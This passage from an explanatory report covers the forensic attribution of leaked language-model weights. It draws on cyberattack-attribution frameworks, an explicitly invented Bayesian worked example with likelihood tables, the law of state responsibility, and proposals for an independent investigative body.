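The tester needs the training order, which normally only the developer has, and the suspect model's token probabilities, which anyone can calculate from leaked weights. If the suspect is a service that returns only text, the tester can estimate the probabilities from its answers. The researchers also tried to identify a model from text it had already written. One version of this test needed several hundred thousand tokens, while another needed only a few hundred but required the developer to retrain part of the model several times on reshuffled data.

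### Checking the proof without receiving the secrets

Developers rarely want to publish their training data. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the order of only one part of it, such as the Wikipedia articles, so that outsiders can run the test on that part.

The developer has to commit to the training order before the leak. Otherwise, anyone with the leaked weights could rank some documents by the probability the model assigns them and present the ranking as a training order. The developer can commit by publishing the root of a Merkle tree of the order when training ends. After a leak, it can then reveal only the agreed part. The outsider should choose the sample from that part, so that the developer can't select only favourable examples.

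Planted marks can work the same way. The developer commits to thousands of them, the outsider picks 100 at random, and the developer reveals only those, so the rest stay secret for later cases.

A *zero-knowledge proof* would reveal even less, because it lets someone prove that they know a secret without disclosing it. *ZK-Trace* (2026) combines such proofs with marks for each recipient, but it covers models that monitor interference with satellite navigation, not language models. For a large leaked model, it is more practical to have an independent examiner run the tests on the developer's computers and publish only the results. Outsiders have to trust the examiner, but they can check that the hashes of the files used match ones the developer published before the leak.

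## Weighing the evidence and naming a developer or a state

When the tests are done, an analyst has a set of findings that differ greatly in strength and may contradict one another. Investigators of cyberattacks have long had to name a culprit from such findings, and some of their methods work for models too.

### What carries over from cyberattacks

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) sorts the questions in an investigation into three levels. Technical questions concern how the intrusion worked, operational questions concern the attack's design and the attacker's profile, and strategic questions concern who is responsible and why. Uncertainty tends to increase from the technical level to the strategic level.

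The five questions about a model fit this scale. The technical questions are which checkpoint the files hold and what it descends from, and hashes and weight comparisons can sometimes settle them. The operational questions are who trained the model and who released it. The strategic question is whether a state stands behind the trainer, and answering it takes sources other than the weights. Rid and Buchanan's example is Moonlight Maze, a series of break-ins at US government agencies that came to light in 1998. Investigators attributed it to Russia only after adding intercepted communications, human sources and overhead images of suspected buildings to the forensic data. For a model, records of chip purchases or electricity use might serve the same purpose.

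*The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz, 2013) describes every step of an attack by four features: the adversary, the capability used, the infrastructure that delivered it, and the victim. If a feature is unknown, the analyst knows to look for it next. In the LLaMA leak, the victim was Meta, the infrastructure was 4chan and a torrent, and the capability was a download link for approved researchers. The adversary would be identified only by the handle "llamanon". The Diamond Model therefore suits the leak, but it has no place for the lineage of model weights or for the several developers who may have trained them.

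In 2018 the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence published a guide to cyber attribution. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026) draws on it to list the indicators that investigators examine. Most of them have a rough equivalent for models.

| Indicator in a cyberattack | Nearest equivalent for a model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tradecraft | Tokenizer, chat template, training habits | Others can copy them |
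| Malware | The weights | A match shows ancestry, not who trained the model last |
| Infrastructure | Upload accounts, servers, error messages | Leaked files come without the developer's servers |
| Intent | Who gains from the model or its release | Several parties may gain |
| Outside sources | Developers' statements, court records, news | They may all repeat one source |

The Congressional Research Service also defines three levels of confidence. High confidence means that investigators believe the attribution beyond a reasonable doubt and see no viable alternative. Moderate confidence means that the evidence is clear and convincing but alternatives are possible. Low confidence means that the evidence points to someone but has significant gaps.

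Other organizations use the same words differently. Sophos' *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language* bases high confidence on sound argument, consistent reporting from multiple sources and few gaps in the intelligence. An analyst with one strong weight comparison and no other evidence could have high confidence by the first definition but not by Sophos', so analysts should state which definition they are using.

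The Congressional Research Service ranks a victim's claim about who attacked it as conjecture, the least authoritative kind of source. This part of US practice suits leaked models poorly, because a victim that developed the model may hold the only copy that could confirm whose model it is.

### Tracking a model before naming anyone

Security companies often follow an attacker for years without naming a person or a country. They group related activity into a *cluster* and give it a neutral label. Berninger (2019), in *Going ATOMIC*, wrote that FireEye had 50 named groups and thousands of clusters that it had not attributed to anyone. Google labels clusters in the early stages of investigation with the prefix UNC, for "uncategorized". Mandiant, Google's security arm, warns against rash judgments but adds that too much caution can delay action. Using these clusters lets it report what it knows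 before it names anyone.

The same approach would have worked for Miqu. The leaked files, 152334H's conversion and the 103-billion-weight merge all shared weights, so an analyst could have put them under one label on the first day and added Mistral's name after Mensch's post. The label should point to a list of hashes, because different analysts may give the same weights different names. *Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), a study from the US research organization RAND, found four companies using four names for roughly the same Russian hacking group.

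A label should also leave out the analyst's conclusion. Unit 42, another security team, includes a suspected motive in its labels. For example, CL-STA-0001 denotes a cluster of suspected state-sponsored activity. A similar tag on a model would mostly record the analyst's first guess, which later readers might mistake for a finding.

Analysts can also grade their confidence in a link between a cluster and a known developer. Google Threat Intelligence's *Suspected Attribution* uses "confirmed" for full confidence, "suspected" for high or moderate confidence, and "possible association" for low confidence.

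Attributing a leaked model differs from attributing a cyberattack mainly because the weights are fixed. Attackers reuse servers, make mistakes and react to publicity, which gives analysts new evidence. Rid and Buchanan report that the operators of Careto, a Spanish-language spying campaign, dismantled it within an hour of Kaspersky's report on it. A set of weights provides no new evidence of this kind, but anyone who holds it can repeat every test years later with better methods, which is rarely possible with a break-in.

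### Combining the findings with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows how far a finding should move an analyst from one hypothesis towards another. For hypotheses A and B and evidence E, its odds form is

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | B)].

The left side is the odds of A against B after seeing the evidence, and the first bracket is the odds before. The second bracket is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if A is true than if B is. A ratio of 1 means the evidence doesn't favor either.

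Everything in the following case is invented, including the numbers. Police find an unknown model on a seized disk, and an analyst wants to know who trained it last. There are three candidates. Aster and Birch sell AI services in China, and Cedar sells them in the United States. The fourth hypothesis is "someone else". The analyst has four findings:

- The chat template is Aster's.
- The model reliably knows about events up to May 2026, and Birch and Cedar were both training models around then.
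- It gives official Chinese answers to political questions in several languages.
- Its weights match a base model that Birch has published.

Before the tests, the analyst gives each company a probability of 20 percent and "someone else" 40 percent. Each ratio in the table compares a hypothesis with "someone else", so the ratios for "someone else" are all 1.

| | Aster | Birch | Cedar | Someone else |
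|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Template | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Knowledge cutoff | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Refusals and official answers | 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Weight match | 0.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Product | 2.5 | 25 | 0.125 | 1 |
| Probability | 9% | 87% | under 1% | 3% |

Multiplying down each column gives the product, and dividing each product by their sum, 28.625, gives the probability.

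The ratio of 10 for the weight match means that Birch would be ten times as likely as an average unnamed developer to build on this base. The ratio isn't higher because the question here is who trained the model last, and anyone can download a public base model. A weight comparison can give a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁰, but that p-value concerns whether the model descends from Birch's base, which is no longer in doubt.

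An analyst can calculate likelihood ratios for ancestry from published error rates. For example, HuRef has a detection rate of 94.3 percent at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, so a match is about 94 times as likely if one model descends from the other as it is if they are unrelated. The analyst usually has to estimate the ratios for evidence about who did the training.

### Counting one clue twice

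The table contains a mistake. The analyst puts the same political questions to Birch's public base model and finds that it censors just as much. Anyone who built on that base would probably have inherited the censorship, so the refusals and the weight match have a common cause. The likelihood ratio for a second clue has to take the first as given:

P(E₁ and E₂ | A) = P(E₁ | A) × P(E₂ | A and E₁).

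Once the analyst has counted the weight match, the refusals are about equally probable under all four hypotheses, and their ratio is 1.

| | Aster | Birch | Cedar | Someone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product with refusals set to 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Probability | 7% | 74% | 4% | 15% |

Counting the refusals separately had raised the odds favoring Birch over "someone else" from 5:1 to 25:1. Similar double counting is easy to miss elsewhere. A tokenizer and its special tokens are usually copied together, two output tests may both reflect the same training data, and three news stories may rest on one forum post. The analyst can check each pair of clues for a single event that would produce both.

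Leaving out "someone else" would also inflate the result. With only the three companies in the calculation, Birch would be back at 87 percent, because the three probabilities would have to add up to 100 percent.

Rid and Buchanan would distrust this exercise because they argue that no technical routine can calculate or quantify attribution. They warn of "faux-precision", in which formal notation hides a lack of insight. The example partly supports them, because the result changes with the analyst's assumptions. If the analyst had started with 10 percent for each company and 70 percent for "someone else", Birch would have ended at 54 percent. If many small developers build on Birch's model, the analyst might give the weight match a ratio of 3, which would put Birch at 46 percent even with the original starting odds.

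The calculation is still worth doing because the analyst has to write down assumptions that would otherwise stay hidden. Here, it showed that two of them matter more than any further test of refusals. The finding shouldn't, however, present 74 percent as a measurement. The evidence points to Birch, but the answer depends heavily on how many others use Birch's model.

### From a company to a state

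Even if better evidence shows that Birch trained the model, whether a state was behind it is a separate question. Herbert Lin, who studies cyber policy, notes that naming the party ultimately responsible for an attack raises legal and political questions much more than other kinds of attribution do.

The law of state responsibility applies here, as set out by the UN's International Law Commission in articles completed in 2001. A state is responsible for the acts of its own organs, such as its army or a ministry. It is also responsible for a private company that exercises governmental authority under its law, and for people or companies acting on its instructions or under its direction or control, such as a private laboratory working to a ministry's orders. Owning a company doesn't by itself make a state responsible for what the company does, because a state-owned laboratory may make its own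 decisions.

The test for state control can be strict. In the 1986 Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels. But the court did not treat the rebels' abuses as American acts, because that would have required effective American control of the operations in question. By that standard, a government grant or a supply of cheap computing power would not make a company's model the state's work. Kenny adds in *Case Studies in the Attribution of Cyber Operations to a State* that cyber operations can pass through several countries at once and that geographical evidence is easy to hide or manipulate.

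These rules apply to wrongful acts, and training a language model isn't normally one. They matter directly if someone stole the weights or used the model in an attack. In other cases, a government investigating a rival state's links to a model wants to know whether that state funded or ordered its development, whatever the legal position.

A model's refusals can't show whether a company acted alone or on a ministry's orders. China's content rules bind private and state-directed services alike, so the likelihood ratio between the two explanations is close to 1. Language has the same limitation, since Chinese comments in a training script may suggest who wrote it but not who paid for the work.

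Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators who find that local Shia activists carried out a cyberattack and assume that Iran ordered it, although the evidence only identifies the activists. An analyst who sees a model give official Chinese answers and concludes that Beijing built it makes the same mistake.

Useful evidence would include contracts, budgets, orders, shared staff or shared buildings. Rid and Buchanan praise a 2014 investigation by the security company CrowdStrike. A researcher traced the handle "cpyy", used in a series of break-ins, to a man named Chen Ping. Chen's online photographs, in an album labelled "office", led to the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army unit. Rid and Buchanan caution, however, that a personal link may not be enough on its own. A similar search could start from an uploader's handle, but it might identify only the leaker's employer, which may not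 be the model's developer.

The Congressional Research Service notes that security companies generally avoid naming states and attribute attacks to the groups they track. Outside analysts of models have even more reason to name only the company, because they rarely see evidence about state control.

### Writing the finding

A finding should answer each question separately, since confidence in each answer will differ. The table shows how a finding in the invented case might look, using the Congressional Research Service's definitions.

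| Part | What the finding would say |
|---|---|
| Files | The set captured on the date in the custody log, identified by its Merkle root |
| Claim 1 | The model descends from Birch's public base model. High confidence. |
| Claim 2 | Birch did the later training. Low confidence. |
| Evidence for claim 2 | Birch often builds on this base, and the knowledge cutoff fits its schedule |
| Evidence against claim 2 | The chat template is Aster's |
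| Evidence set aside | Official Chinese answers, because the base model gives them too |
| Alternatives rejected | Distillation into new weights, which would not produce the weight match |
| Alternatives still open | Aster or an unnamed developer built on Birch's base |
| What would change claim 2 | An earlier checkpoint from any developer, or another model that shares the later changes |
| Leaker and state involvement | No finding |

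Claim 2 gets low confidence, even though Birch is a much stronger candidate than any other, because the evidence has a large gap. Nobody has established who else was building on the base model. If Birch produced a convincing earlier checkpoint, confidence could go straight from low to high.

Someone who has not worked on the case should try to disprove the finding before it is released. For important cases, Rid and Buchanan suggest a *red team*, a separate group that checks the work or repeats the whole process. When the evidence is model weights, the red team can start from the same files and choose its own tests. This works best if the red team doesn't know which developer the first team named.

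### What to publish

Governments often attribute cyber operations without publishing their evidence. In October 2016, US agencies issued a joint statement blaming Russia for hacking the Democratic National Committee. According to *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0*, the statement offered no evidence. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* found that only some official attributions mention evidence and few give a level of confidence.

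Rid and Buchanan make three arguments for publishing more detail: it makes a claim more credible, lets outsiders improve on it, and helps others defend themselves. But the target learns from the detail too. Davis and colleagues describe how Mandiant released more than 3,000 technical indicators in 2013 with its report on APT1, a hacking group that it linked to the Chinese army. Mandiant acknowledged that publication would shorten the indicators' useful life. Despite this detail, China rejected the report, and the head of another security company said that Mandiant had not properly ruled out other culprits.

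Test prompts and planted triggers lose much of their value once they are public, but a weight comparison loses much less. A thief may learn to disguise the next model, but can't change the copies that other people already hold. An analyst can therefore publish the hashes, the code for the weight tests and the results, while withholding some prompts for an independent reviewer. A dated commitment to those prompts would show that the analyst had not chosen them to fit the result.

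Naming a state can also have diplomatic consequences. Egloff and Smeets, in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, treat the decision to go public as a trade-off among many considerations, including the wider geopolitical situation. Levite, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution*, write that the two countries' different understandings of public attribution increasingly harm relations between them. A mistaken accusation about a model could add to that harm, which is another reason to separate a well-supported claim about a company from a guess about its government.

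### Proposals for an independent body

Accusers usually have interests of their own, so several groups have proposed an international body to investigate cyberattacks. Microsoft suggested one modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and a paper for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, proposed a council that would also settle disputes between states. Davis and colleagues, whose study Microsoft sponsored, argued for a body with no state members and no power to punish. They reasoned that governments often withhold evidence and make accusations for political purposes, and that they would steer the body away from their own operations.

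The proposed consortium would have 20 to 40 experts from companies, universities and research organizations. A victim would ask for an investigation, and a minority vote of the members would be enough to accept the case. Members would first analyse the evidence separately, giving less weight to indicators that are easy to fake. They would then look for a consensus and record minority opinions if they failed to reach one. The accused and other affected parties would have a set period to respond before publication.

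Davis and colleagues concede that some cases need intelligence that only governments have, and they say little about funding. Independence from states is also hard to guarantee. They mention accusations that Kaspersky overlooked suspected Russian attacks and note that the CIA's investment fund helped finance FireEye. They expect that a varied enough membership would weaken state influence.

Leaked models suit this design better than most cyberattacks do. Every member could receive an identical copy of the evidence and test it without access to a victim's network, and much of the work would need no secret intelligence. But many people with the right skills work for the companies that would be suspects. Davis and colleagues propose letting members withdraw from a case, which would help only if enough experts remained. It would be safer for outside researchers to run the tests and for developers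 to supply only reference measurements.

The rule that a victim must request the investigation would also have to change. When weights are published anonymously, nobody yet knows who the victim is, and a developer that recognizes its own model may prefer to keep that secret. The body would need to accept requests from anyone who has the files.
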